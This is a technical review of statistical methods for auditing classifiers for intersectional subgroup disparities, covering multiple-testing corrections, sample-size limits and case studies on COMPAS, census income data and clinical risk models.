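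### Which attributes the auditor must name

Slice Finder, SliceLine, DivExplorer, the original bias scan and AFISP can search any predictors, sensitive or not. The other methods require the auditor to name either one protected class or a set of sensitive attributes, and then search the combinations. For exact search, this requirement is mostly a design choice, since the solver could take tumour size or postcode as input just as easily as race. The table compares the methods with a single greedy tree.

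| Method | Sensitive attributes named? | Continuous predictors | Pure interaction of two predictors | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree | Usually not | Finds cut-offs | Usually missed | None |
| Slice Finder | No | Bands | Found if large enough | Skips subgroups inside flagged ones |
| SliceLine, DivExplorer | No | Bands | Found if large enough | Complete within size and depth limits |
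| Bias scan | No | Bands, which it can merge | Possible, but untested in its original form | Best set for one predictor at a time |
| Conditional Bias Scan | One protected class | Bands, which it can merge | Possible if one predictor defines the class | Best set for one predictor at a time |
| GerryFair | Yes | Used directly | Usually missed | None with linear regression |
| Exact search | Yes | Bands | Found if it is the worst subgroup | Worst subgroup in the sample, if the solver finishes |
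| Generative search | Yes | Tested only on yes-or-no attributes | Possible, but untested | None |
| AFISP | No | Rules can include cut-offs | Untested | None |

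## How can an auditor tell whether a discovered subgroup is real?

A search through thousands of subgroups will turn up disparities even in a classifier that treats everyone alike. If an auditor tests 10,000 subgroups at the 5% level and no disparity exists, about 500 will look significant on average. Subgroups that share many members tend to give the same test result, so one audit might produce 50 chance findings and another 2,000.

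Chance also exaggerates the gaps. Suppose each subgroup has 100 members, no two subgroups overlap, and the true approval rate is 50% in all of them. The lowest observed rate will typically be about 13 points below the true rate among 100 subgroups, 16 points below among 1,000, and 19 points below among 10,000.

Real disparities also look larger than they are, in the same way. If a subgroup of 100 people has a true rate of 40%, and the rate for everyone else is known to be 50%, the true gap is 10 points. In a single test at the 5% level, an observed gap must be at least 9.8 points to be significant, so significant gaps average about 14 points. With a threshold corrected for 1,000 tests, the observed gap must be at least 20 points, so every reported gap is at least double the true one.

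### Testing on separate data

ALD and FairTest avoid this inflation by measuring each subgroup on people whose data was not used in the search. Von Zahn and colleagues warn that p-values come out too low if an auditor finds and tests subgroups with the same records. Zhang and colleagues recommend growing a tree on one part of the data and estimating performance in its leaves on the other. Once the tree is fixed, each leaf can be treated like any other group, so the usual formulas give valid confidence intervals for it in large samples.

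Splitting the sample in half widens the margin of error by 41% and makes a disparity harder for the search to detect. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, where the classifier was wrong for 30% of older women and 10% of everyone else, the chi-squared statistic for sex or age at the root would fall from 19.6 to about 10. A conditional inference tree would usually still split. With 400 people, the statistic would fall from 7.8 to 3.9, the value at which the tree stopped in the earlier sample of 200.

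Splitting the data can still require fewer people than correcting for every subgroup searched. Suppose an auditor searches 10,000 subgroups in one half of the data and picks five to test in the other. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 10-point gap from a known rate of 50%, the auditor needs about 290 members of the subgroup in the test half, or about 580 across both halves. Testing all 10,000 subgroups on the full data requires about 730 members of the subgroup. This comparison assumes that the search half leads to the right subgroup.

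The result of a random split depends partly on chance, so the auditor should fix the split in advance, like the other settings of the search. If one person has several records, they all have to go into the same half. Splitting cannot correct a flaw that both halves share, such as records that all come from one unusual year.

### Corrections when subgroups overlap

The auditor still has to correct for the number of subgroups tested on the second half. The Bonferroni correction is valid however much the subgroups overlap, but it is stricter than necessary when they do, because it counts "women over 60" and "women over 61" as two separate tests even though they contain nearly the same people.

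Overlap matters more for the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits only the expected share of findings that are due to chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that the correction works in large samples if the subgroups share no members, or if they overlap but the measure is yes-or-no for each person, such as whether the classifier made an error. In the yes-or-no case, a chance excess of errors among shared members moves both subgroups' p-values in the same direction, and statisticians already knew that the correction tolerates this kind of dependence.

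The proof compares each subgroup with a rate known in advance and looks for gaps in one direction. ALD compares each subgroup with everyone outside it and looks in both directions, so the proof does not cover it. Cherian and Candès expect the correction to hold more widely, and in their experiments with census data the share of false reports stayed well below the 10% limit even when the assumptions failed. A cautious auditor can use Benjamini and Yekutieli's version, which allows any dependence among the tests. For m tests, it divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.2 for 100 tests.

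Near-duplicate subgroups can make false findings seem rarer than they are. Suppose ALD's 25 trees describe one real disparity in 38 slightly different ways, such as "women over 59" and "women over 62". The report could then include two unrelated chance findings and still keep the share of false ones at 5%. A reader who merged the duplicates would see three disparities, two of them false. The 5% limit also applies to the full list, so an auditor who publishes only the three largest gaps can't rely on it. Those gaps will often come from small groups, where chance exaggerates gaps most.

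### How many people a subgroup needs

For a comparison with a known rate p, the number of subgroup members needed is roughly

n = (z + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / gap².

Here z is the number of standard errors that the corrected threshold requires, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection. For one test at the 5% level, z is 1.96, so detecting a 10-point gap from 50% requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196 people. After a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, z is 4.06 and the number rises to about 600.

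| True gap from 50% | One test | 1,000 tests | 10 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 | 2,400 | 4,470 |
| 10 points | 196 | 600 | 1,120 |
| 20 points | 49 | 150 | 280 |
| 30 points | 22 | 67 | 124 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed, a far larger increase than going from 1,000 tests to 10 million causes. If half of a subgroup's members reoffended, testing its false positive rate takes twice as many defendants as the table gives.

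### The resolution limit

Some subgroups are too small to show a statistically significant disparity, however the classifier treats their members. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this the resolution limit of intersectionality. They calculated how many members of a subgroup a classifier must refuse before a single test at the 5% level finds a disadvantage.

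| Refused in the whole population | Refusals needed in the subgroup |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 |
| 40% | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 9 of 10 |
| 90% | 35 of 35 |

The last row comes from multiplying probabilities. If the classifier refuses 90% of people, the chance that it refuses everyone in a random group of 35 is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off for one direction of a two-sided test. After a correction for 1,000 tests, a group in which everyone is refused would need about 101 members to meet the cut-off.

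For large groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a standard test based on the normal distribution. If there are fewer than 30 approvals or refusals in the subgroup or outside it, they switch to a Bayesian method. They start by treating all rates as equally plausible, update this with the observed counts, and then draw many plausible pairs of rates for the subgroup and everyone else. They report a disparity if the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero. In New York's sample audit, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women. With the same starting assumption, their true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

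#### The significant-excess measure

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure called significant excess, which reflects how severe a disparity is as well as whether it is statistically significant. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the disparity's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. If a subgroup's approval rate is 20 points below everyone else's and the interval runs from 8 to 32 points, the excess is 8 points. If the interval runs from −5 to 45 points, the excess is zero, even though the observed gap is the same.

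Averaging the excess over all subgroups gives one score for a model. However, the score's intervals are not corrected for multiple tests, although the paper does correct its separate count of violations. The average also falls when an auditor adds subgroups that are too small to certify. If one subgroup has an excess of 10 points and the rest have none, the average is 1 point across 10 subgroups and 0.1 points across 100.

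The paper also measures how often the test fails to certify a real disparity. In a simulation, the classifier correctly identified 85% of positive cases in the main group and 70% in the disadvantaged groups. The test certified this 15-point gap about 95% of the time when a subgroup had 120 positive cases, about half the time when it had 30, and 9% of the time when it had five. In a companion experiment, the test certified 7% of the subgroups that had no gap, so a test on five cases provides almost no information.

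Real datasets can be just as uninformative. A test set of 500 German credit records contained about 31 subgroups, but an average of only 0.3 subgroups had a certified disparity. The model could be fair, or the sample could be too small to show that it isn't. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* therefore recommends treating an uncertified subgroup as unresolved and publishing its raw gap, interval and size, along with the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or combine similar groups. If the auditor has other reasons to suspect harm, the paper recommends examining how the organisation makes its decisions and which features it uses.

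The paper also uses the strength of the evidence to guide training, so that a model does not lose accuracy by trying to close gaps that are due to chance. But training then largely ignores real disparities in small groups.

An audit that counts only statistically significant gaps also gives organisations a reason to keep little data, since fewer gaps reach significance when there are fewer records. To address this problem, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes how to build fairness metrics from hypothesis tests and reports experiments in which its metrics rewarded collecting more data.

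### One node, the whole tree and the leaves

Tree methods are often said to control false positives at 5%. That limit can apply to a single node, to the whole tree or to the estimates in the leaves, but most methods guarantee it only for a single node.

Conditional inference trees and trees that use similar tests provide this control at a single node. The control also applies at the root, so if no disparity exists anywhere, the tree will make no splits at least 95% of the time. The unfairness tree's simulated false positive rate of 4.8% was measured in this situation.

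The protection against false splits weakens when the data contain real subgroups. Suppose a tree correctly divides people into four subgroups that have no further differences within them. It then tests each subgroup for another split, with up to a 5% chance of a false one each time. The chance of at least one false split can reach about 19%, or about 56% with 16 subgroups. Neher and Wolfson acknowledge that they control the error rate at each node, but not the chance that a given predictor appears somewhere in the tree.

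A stricter threshold would help, but it may require more than 500 shuffles. A tree with five levels of splits has up to 31 nodes to test, and dividing 0.05 by 31 gives about 0.0016, which is below the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles can produce. Even with more shuffles, the correction would be only approximate, because the data determine which nodes the tree tests.

Even if every split is real, the choice of cuts exaggerates the differences between leaves, so valid intervals for the leaves must account for how the cuts were chosen. Neher and Wolfson describe their leaf estimates as exploratory and leave such intervals to future work.

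| Method | Control at one node | Control over the whole result | Valid intervals for the leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | No | No | On separate data |
| Conditional inference tree, unfairness tree | Yes | Only if no disparity exists | On separate data |
| Parameter instability tree, FairTree | In large samples | Only if no disparity exists | On separate data |
| PASD | No, but pruning removes weak splits | No | On separate data |
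| FairTest, ALD | Not needed, because the tests come later | Through corrected tests on the second part | From the second part |

Even in the last row, the intervals lose their guarantee if the auditor looks at the second part and then reports only the worst leaves. An auditor with five leaves can avoid this by calculating a 99% interval for each, which gives at least 95% confidence that all five intervals contain the true values.

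### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

Cherian and Candès offer a way to choose subgroups after seeing the data without splitting it. The auditor first defines a family of subgroups, such as every combination of race, sex and age band. The procedure then finds a margin of error wide enough for the whole family:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all.
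2. Calculate how much each subgroup's disparity has changed from the original data, and scale the changes so that tiny groups do not dominate.
3. Record the largest scaled change in any subgroup.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and take the value that 95% of the results stay below, called t*.

The lower bound for the disparity in subgroup G is then

observed disparity − t* × s(G) / P(G)²,

where P(G) is the subgroup's share of the data and s(G) is its scaling factor. With the scaling that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin doubles when the share falls from 4% to 1%. Below a chosen minimum, such as 1%, it grows much faster, and a fall from 1% to 0.5% quadruples it.

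The bounds hold for every subgroup in the family simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the auditor can search them all and report whichever looks worst. The method also accounts for overlap between subgroups. Estimates for "women over 60" and "women over 61" change almost identically from sample to sample, so including both barely widens the margin, whereas the Bonferroni correction would count them as two tests.

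The family can even be infinite, as long as it is not too flexible. One such family contains every group defined by a minimum and a maximum on each of several numeric predictors, including the leaves of any tree grown on those predictors. In principle, an auditor could therefore grow a tree on all the data and still obtain valid bounds. But step 3 would require searching through every such group in every new sample. To report disparities in an infinite family, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, growing a tree on one part, and testing its leaves on the other.

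The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations, bounds intended to hold 90% of the time held in 81% to 87% of trials with up to 400 records, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600.

#### Reporting a disparity and certifying its absence

Cherian and Candès separate two tasks that audits often merge. An auditor flags a subgroup by reporting that its disparity exceeds a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and certifies one by showing that its disparity is below the tolerance. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of even one false certificate but only the expected share of flags that are false.

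A subgroup can fail both tests. If a subgroup of 50 people has an observed gap of 2 points and a margin of error of 14, the true gap could be zero or well over 5. An audit that flags no subgroup here has not shown that the classifier is fair.

A tolerance also keeps large samples from producing trivial findings. With 1,000 people and a rate near 50%, an observed gap of 8 points is about five standard errors from zero but only 1.9 from a tolerance of 5 points. This is very strong evidence of a disparity but only modest evidence that it exceeds the tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) bases its tests on this distinction between detectable and unacceptable disparities. The tests require the auditor to state beforehand which direction counts as harmful, and they use empirical likelihood instead of repeated resampling.

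### Trees that change with the sample

A slightly different sample can produce a different tree. Changing an early split changes every rule below it, so a small random difference at the root can alter the whole report. A single tree is easy to interpret, but Zhang and colleagues mention this high variability as its disadvantage.

The rules may change more than the subgroups do. In the example of 1,000 people, older women had their own leaf whichever predictor came first. An auditor checking stability should therefore compare the people in the leaves. One way is to grow 100 trees on random samples of the records and count how many have a leaf that largely matches the reported subgroup. If 90 do, the subgroup does not depend on a few unusual records. If only 12 do, it may still be real, but its boundaries are uncertain.

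Agreement among such trees is weaker evidence than it looks, because the samples come from the same records and a chance pattern in those records will reappear in most of the samples. For example, any two of ALD's trees share about 63% of their people. Even if several trees find the same subgroup, the auditor still has to test it on the other half of the data.

Neher and Wolfson ran a different check on data from a trial of heart attack treatments. They fitted six risk models on 20% of the patients, grew the trees on 60% and measured the leaves again on the remaining 20%. The two sets of leaf estimates correlated strongly. Excluding leaves with fewer than 50 patients gave a reasonable balance between stable estimates and keeping subgroups in the report. The check shows that the disparities in a given tree carried over to new patients, but because the rules stayed fixed, it does not show that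 new patients would have produced the same tree.

### Does the disparity come from the combination?

A confirmed disparity among older women may just be the sum of separate age and sex disparities. Suppose a bank approves 60% of younger men, 50% of younger women, 50% of older men and 40% of older women. A tree with enough data will produce a leaf for older women, and a test on separate data will confirm that they fare worst. But the interaction contrast is 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0, so the 20-point gap between older women and younger men is a 10-point age gap plus a 10-point sex gap.

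The shape of the tree can also mislead. Suppose there are 600 women and 400 men, half of each group is over 60, and the approval rates are as follows.

| | 60 or under | Over 60 | Chi-squared for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 40% | 6.1 |
| Men | 65% | 55% | 4.2 |

The tree splits by sex first. If the data also include one irrelevant predictor, a further split needs a chi-squared of about 5.0. Older men and older women face the same 10-point penalty, but there are fewer men, so only the women's data reach that threshold. The tree therefore splits the women by age but not the men, which makes the penalty appear to fall only on older women.

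To test for a combined effect, the auditor has to estimate the contrast, preferably on data that the search did not use. This takes many more people than finding a gap. With groups of equal size and rates near 50%, each added condition doubles the standard error, because the contrast adds and subtracts twice as many rates, each estimated from half as many people.

| Quantity | Groups compared | People needed to detect 10 points |
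|---|---|---|
| Gap by one predictor | 2 | 785 |
| Contrast of two predictors | 4 | 3,140 |
| Contrast of three predictors | 8 | 12,560 |

Many audits will be able to show that older women fare badly, but not why. A contrast near zero with a wide interval is as inconclusive as a gap in a tiny subgroup.

#### A test of existing metrics with five kinds of bias

At the 2025 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), Kanubala and Valera asked whether published intersectional fairness metrics can distinguish an interaction between attributes from the sum of their separate effects. They simulated loan decisions for 10,000 applicants under each of five scenarios, using coefficients for gender, race and their product.

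| Scenario | Gender | Race | Gender × race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple (added effects) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

The four metrics applied to the decisions include demographic disparity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest, and Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted gap. The scores rose from the single-attribute scenario to the intersectional, the multiple and then the compounded one. They also rose steadily in separate runs that increased either the added effects or the interaction, so an auditor cannot tell from a high score which of the two caused it.

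They then trained a logistic regression on three-quarters of each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions for the rest. In the multiple and compounded scenarios, most scores were higher for the predictions than for the original decisions. Some metrics also showed a disparity in the scenario without bias.

The ranking of the scenarios is weaker evidence than it appears. Kanubala and Valera code gender and race as 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only for Black women. The "intersectional" scenario therefore mixes single and combined effects, whereas their definition requires a pure interaction. They also set the coefficients rather than the approval rates, so the disparities may differ in size between scenarios, and they drew each dataset only once.

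Their finding that the metrics give no false alarm on the unbiased decisions has a similar weakness. They rescaled each metric so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. The lowest-scoring dataset therefore gets a 0 even if its original score was high.

The broader conclusion still holds despite these problems, because simple arithmetic supports it. In each row below, the lowest rate is 0.4 and the highest is 0.6, so demographic disparity is always 0.33.

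| Rates: both characteristics, first only, second only, neither | Demographic disparity | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.33 | −0.2 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.4 |

Kanubala and Valera advise auditors to consider the source of subgroup gaps before reporting them. They recommend developing causal methods that separate the direct, indirect and combined effects of the attributes. The contrast alone describes a pattern in the rates but does not explain it. A non-zero contrast for older women could arise because the classifier treats them differently, or because few older women in the data have a full employment record. Separating these explanations requires assumptions about how age, sex and employment affect one another, and the audit data alone cannot confirm those assumptions.

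The source of a disparity affects what an organisation should fix. If older women face separate penalties for age and sex that add together, removing the age penalty also helps older men but leaves the sex penalty in place. If the penalty applies only to the combination, correcting the average rates for women and for older people can still leave older women at a disadvantage.

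## What have these searches found in real data?

Most of the disparities these searches have found in real data were already broadly known. The newer results mainly refine known disparities, for example by identifying which defendants or patients they affect most. Researchers checked only some of these results on people whose data was not used in the search.

### COMPAS

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The records include each person's COMPAS risk score from 1 to 10, criminal history and any new arrest within two years, which researchers count as reoffending. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants "high risk" more often than white defendants. According to Boxer and colleagues, follow-up analyses agreed, but also found the scores well calibrated for Black defendants.

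Four research groups have since searched these records for subgroups.

| Search | Predictors searched | Measure | Check on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and G'Sell | Sex, age group, degree of charge and three counts of juvenile offences, with race as the named attribute | Change in the racial gap in false positive rates | None reported on separate data |
| von Zahn and colleagues | Race alone in the main results | Both error rates | Second half of the data |
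| Boxer and colleagues | All attributes except the one that defines the protected class | False positives, predicted risk and calibration | Permutation test |
| Zhang and colleagues | Age, sex, race, degree of charge and prior offences | Specificity and sensitivity | Separate test set |

#### Young men under COMPAS and under a simple count

Chouldechova and G'Sell compared COMPAS with a simple count of prior offences, using 6,150 defendants recorded as African American or Caucasian. They chose cut-offs at which the two methods labelled similar shares high risk, 39% for COMPAS and 42% for the count. COMPAS was right in 66% of cases and the count in 64%. Despite this similar accuracy, the two methods gave different labels to 32% of defendants, compared with about 48% expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated.

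The parameter instability tree then searched for subgroups in which the choice of method changes the racial gap in false positive rates. It produced seven, defined by sex, age group and degree of charge, and did not use the juvenile counts. Among young men, the gap between Black and white defendants was large under COMPAS and close to zero under the count. The overall figures did not show these differences between subgroups.

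Chouldechova and G'Sell accept that different rates of reoffending partly explain why the gaps vary between subgroups. But they point out that this can't explain a difference between the two methods within a single subgroup, because both methods label the same people.

The near-zero gap does not show that the count works well for young men. A rule that labelled all of them low risk would also have no racial gap, and young defendants have had less time to build up a record. The tree also would not reveal a racial gap that both methods share. Without a check on other defendants, the contrast among young men may be exaggerated.

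#### ALD's results by race

Von Zahn and colleagues' main COMPAS results are the most statistically significant subgroups in the half of the data reserved for testing. For these results, they gave ALD race as its only predictor, so the search could group racial categories together but could not combine race with age or sex.

| Subgroup | People | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in false negative rate |
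|---|---|---|---|
| African American or Native American | 1,586 | 0.227 | −0.214 |
| African American | 1,581 | 0.227 | −0.211 |
| Caucasian or Asian | About 1,077 | −0.146 | 0.131 |

The first two subgroups differ by five people, and the third is largely the same disparity seen from the other side. (The paper gives the third subgroup's size as 10,773, but also as 34.90% of the test half, which is about 1,077.) ALD therefore confirmed ProPublica's finding on data the search had not used, but an auditor could have done the same by testing each racial category in turn.

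Ranking by magnitude gave a less familiar result, placing first the 168 defendants whose race is recorded as "Other". Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may predict worst for this group. But the group's two error gaps have opposite signs, so COMPAS may have labelled fewer of its members high risk without making more mistakes about them.

The paper's only COMPAS result that combines attributes is in a figure illustrating ALD's reports. The tree used age, gender and race, and split all 6,172 defendants by age first. The absolute odds difference was 0.237 for people over 45, 0.217 for people under 25 and only 0.009 for those in between. Among the under-25s, it was 0.252 for the 246 women and 0.185 for the 1,101 men. These values come from the whole dataset rather than the test half, and they do not show the direction of the errors.

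The tree then divided the young men by race, but it kept Black and white men in the same leaf. This seems at odds with Chouldechova and G'Sell's result. The likely reason is that ALD builds its trees to find differences in the total number of errors, and extra false negatives among white men can offset extra false positives among Black men.

#### Black men, and older men with few offences

Boxer and colleagues ran their Conditional Bias Scan separately for several protected classes. Among Black defendants, the scan picked out men. COMPAS labelled 44% of the Black men who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 19% of other men who did not reoffend. This gap of 25 percentage points is larger than the known gap of 22 points for both sexes together (42% compared with 20%).

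The same figures imply that the racial gap among women is below 22 points, because each overall rate must lie between the rates for men and women. This refines what ProPublica found, but checking a short list of groups that combined race with sex would have revealed it too.

An auditor working from a list of sensitive attributes chosen in advance would be less likely to find the age results. Among defendants under 25, the scan found the largest disparity in false positives for those arrested on felony charges. Some disparity by age is expected, because 56% of younger defendants reoffended, compared with 46% of older ones, and a calibrated score produces more false positives in a group with a higher reoffending rate.

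The other age result concerns calibration. The scores looked well calibrated when all defendants aged 25 or over were compared with all younger ones. But among men with at most five prior offences, the older men reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores. Errors in the opposite direction among other older defendants must have roughly balanced this difference, since it didn't appear in the overall comparison. This is the best example in the COMPAS studies of a disparity that a comparison by one attribute conceals, and the rule defining the subgroup combines age, sex and criminal record.

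These results were statistically significant in a permutation test. They depend on a model of how COMPAS would score members of the class if membership made no difference. The 2026 version of the paper by Boxer and colleagues adds a second application and reports significant intersectional biases in a model trained on German credit records.

#### Prior offences and age

Zhang and colleagues ran their PASD tree on five candidate predictors without naming a protected class. For specificity (1 minus the false positive rate), the most common tree across 1,000 random seeds used only prior offences and age.

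| Prior offences | Age | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | Any | Over 70% |
| 7 to 14 | 37 or under | Over 70% |
| 6 or fewer | 37 or under | About 40% |
| 4 to 14 | 38 or over | About 40% |
| 3 or fewer | 38 or over | About 10% |

The absence of race from this tree does not contradict the other studies. The rates in the table differ by 60 points or more, compared with a 22-point gap by race, so a greedy search would tend to split on offences and age first. If Black defendants in these records have longer criminal histories on average, those splits also account for part of the racial gap. To find out whether a gap remains, an auditor would have to compare Black and white defendants within each leaf.

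Much of the pattern would also be expected from any risk score that uses criminal history. People with long records reoffend more often, so such a score labels more of them high risk, including more of those who do not reoffend. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis was not aimed at the debate over racial bias.

#### Agreement between the four searches

The searches agree most clearly about age. Each of the three tree methods produced subgroups defined partly by age, and Boxer and colleagues found disparities by age when they made it the protected class. Their scan of Black defendants could also have used age, but its result did not involve it. Both searches that treated race as the attribute of interest found a large racial gap in false positives, one among young men and the other among men of all ages. Prior offences appear in two sets of results. Chouldechova and G'Sell could hardly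 have found them, because they were comparing COMPAS with the count of prior offences itself.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. All four studies used records from the same county, so anything peculiar to its police, courts or record-keeping could affect all of their results.

### Adult census incomes

The Adult dataset holds about 48,000 American census records, each labelled with whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Von Zahn and colleagues ran ALD on it with five predictors: age, sex, race, marital status and relationship within the household. The three most significant subgroups each covered about 40% of the test half of the data and consisted of married men. Von Zahn and colleagues report that these men were about 23 percentage points more likely than everyone else to have a high income.

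The three rules describe almost the same people, so the report's three entries amount to one finding, as with COMPAS. One rule selects husbands who are Asian, Black or white, another selects married men of the same races, and the third selects men whom the census lists as a spouse.

The finding also concerns recorded incomes, not the output of a classifier. It could warn a developer about training data, because a model trained on these records may reproduce their pattern, but it is not evidence that any algorithm treats married men differently. Earlier research had already found a large gap between men and women in the same data, and ALD adds the role of marriage. The published results do not separate the effects of sex and marriage, because "everyone else" includes unmarried men as well as all women.

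Chouldechova and G'Sell used the same records for an invented lending problem, in which people with high incomes deserved loans. They trained one random forest on sex, age, type of employer and years of education, and another that also had race and marital status. Adding those two attributes raised approval rates for both sexes overall, but the tree found large differences between subgroups.

Among married people with more than a high school education, the gap between men and women shrank and even reversed, plausibly because the first model used sex partly as a stand-in for marriage, whereas the second had marital status as an input. Among unmarried people with at least a college education, the gap also shrank considerably, but mainly because the second model approved far fewer men. An auditor who looked only at the change in the gap could mistake this for an improvement in women's treatment.

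#### Planted faults

Debelak tested FairTree on the Adult data by introducing errors for known groups. A random forest trained to predict incomes was 85.5% accurate on people outside its training data. Debelak then altered its predictions for these people, adding a constant error of 0.35 for everyone under 25 and random noise for everyone who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree searched four predictors: age, working hours, years of education and a shuffled copy of age that could not be related to the errors.

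Both versions of FairTree flagged age, hours and education, but not the shuffled copy. The permutation test labelled the planted faults correctly, as bias for age and variance for hours. The fluctuation test labelled both faults as a mixture of bias and variance, which Debelak attributes to the large sample, where even minor natural differences become significant. That label may be right for age, because few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, so the forest's errors probably varied less for them even before the alteration.

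The demonstration also shows how dividing continuous predictors into bands can distort the results. When Debelak grouped age and working hours into bands of ten, FairTree split age at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine, which requires such bands, missed both planted faults and reported men as the problem group. Debelak treats the finding about men as a natural weakness of the forest, unrelated to the planted faults. FairTree could not have reported this weakness because sex was not among its four predictors.

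FairTree found one natural disparity, across years of education. Debelak ranked the predictors by p-value instead of growing a full tree, and so did not test whether FairTree can recover a combination of attributes in real data.

### Medical risk models

#### Deaths after a heart attack

Neher and Wolfson applied the unfairness tree to GUSTO-I, a trial that enrolled 41,021 heart attack patients in 15 countries between 1990 and 1993. They kept the 30,510 who received either streptokinase or tPA, which are clot-dissolving drugs. They used a fifth of these patients to train six models to predict death within 30 days. Two models used only age and Killip class, a grading of heart failure from I to IV. The other four, which included a random forest, used 17 predictors.

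The models looked similar overall, with an AUC between about 0.78 and 0.82. The trees then searched all 17 predictors on another three-fifths of the patients. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class appeared consistently across models, whichever measure of performance the trees used. Which other predictors appeared depended on the measure.

| Measure | Other predictors that the trees selected |
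|---|---|
| Calibration | Enrolment in the United States, more than an hour to relief of chest pain, damage to the front of the heart, earlier cardiovascular disease |
| True positive rate | Few others |
| Precision (share of predicted deaths that occurred) | Height, an earlier heart attack and further Killip classes, less consistently across models |

One of the 17-predictor models underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who waited more than an hour for pain relief and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk for 5,993 American patients without severe heart failure whose heart damage was not classified as being in the front or in an "other" location. Together, these subgroups make up about 60% of the patients searched, yet checking only a list of legally protected attributes would have missed them.

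Some of the other results are less surprising. The two models that used only age and Killip class tended to have the largest and most numerous subgroup errors. When a tree selects sex or blood pressure for one of these models, the split may simply reflect information that the larger models already use.

Most of the subgroups involved three or more variables, which Neher and Wolfson take as a sign that errors often arise from combinations of characteristics. The number of variables alone is weak evidence for this, because any tree with more than four leaves must have at least one rule with three or more conditions. Three separate effects that add up could also produce a rule with three variables.

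The validation is stronger than in most of the COMPAS studies, because the errors found in the leaves mostly reappeared in the remaining fifth of the patients. The trial also assigned the two drugs at random, so doctors' choices between them could not make a good prediction look wrong. But the patients are from the early 1990s, and Neher and Wolfson fitted the six models themselves on about 6,100 people, so the results are not evidence about the scores that hospitals use today.

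#### Lung cancer screening

Zhang and colleagues report a search that mostly found nothing. They tested PLCOm2012, a model that predicts a person's six-year risk of lung cancer, on 48,909 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial. The model's developers had used data from a different trial. PASD searched 11 predictors, including age, education, race and several measures of smoking, for subgroups with a different AUC.

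The tree made no split in 70% of 1,000 runs, and the AUC for the whole test set was 0.68. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's AUC does not vary substantially between subgroups. The runs differed only in how the data used to prune the tree were randomly divided, so the 70% measures how stable the result was, not the probability that no subgroup has a different AUC.

Zhang and colleagues also limited the search to the predictors that PLCOm2012 uses, which do not include sex. The search therefore could not have found that the model ranks women worse than men, or older women worse than anyone else. An auditor can avoid this gap by including variables that the model does not use.

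Disparities in small subgroups would have been hard to detect in any case. The tree allowed leaves of 500 people, but most participants did not develop lung cancer. If 4% of the people in such a leaf did, for example, it would contain 20 cases, and the margin of error for its AUC would be about ±0.13. Because the search used AUC, the result does not rule out poor calibration.

#### Deterioration in hospital

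By contrast, AFISP reported 13 poorly served subgroups in the hospital model that Subbaswamy and colleagues examined, which predicts when patients will deteriorate.

This does not mean the deterioration model performed less evenly across subgroups than PLCOm2012. AFISP searched 91 predictors instead of 11, and its subgroups can overlap, so the same poorly served patients may appear under several descriptions. It also compares each subgroup with a minimum acceptable level of performance, whereas PASD looks for differences between subgroups. If a model performed equally poorly for everyone, AFISP could flag subgroups where PASD found none.

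### Audits of public systems in use

American courts use COMPAS, but the four research groups worked from records that journalists had published. No court, public agency or company appears to have published a tree-based audit of a system it was running.

The closest public-sector example used clustering, which groups similar people without building a tree. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency used a risk profile to help choose which students to investigate for misuse of the grant for living away from home. A 2025 audit covering more than 250,000 students searched for disparities without using protected attributes. The clusters pointed to an already known disparity between students with a non-European migration background and students of Dutch origin.

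The search led to the affected students without using data on ethnicity, which is encouraging for auditors who lack such data. But the clusters alone were not enough to identify what those students had in common. That required outside information on migration background, which an auditor might not think to look for in a system without a known disparity.

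## When is a discovered disparity unfair?

The designers of these searches don't claim that their results prove unfairness. Von Zahn and colleagues call ALD a tool for generating hypotheses about possible bias, which domain experts should inspect with advice from specialists in law, ethics and social science. Neher and Wolfson named their method the unfairness tree, but they use "fair" only as shorthand for a lack of statistical evidence that a model performs differently across groups. In their view, whether such a difference is unfair depends on how people use the model, whom it affects, how large the gap is, and wider ethical and clinical considerations.

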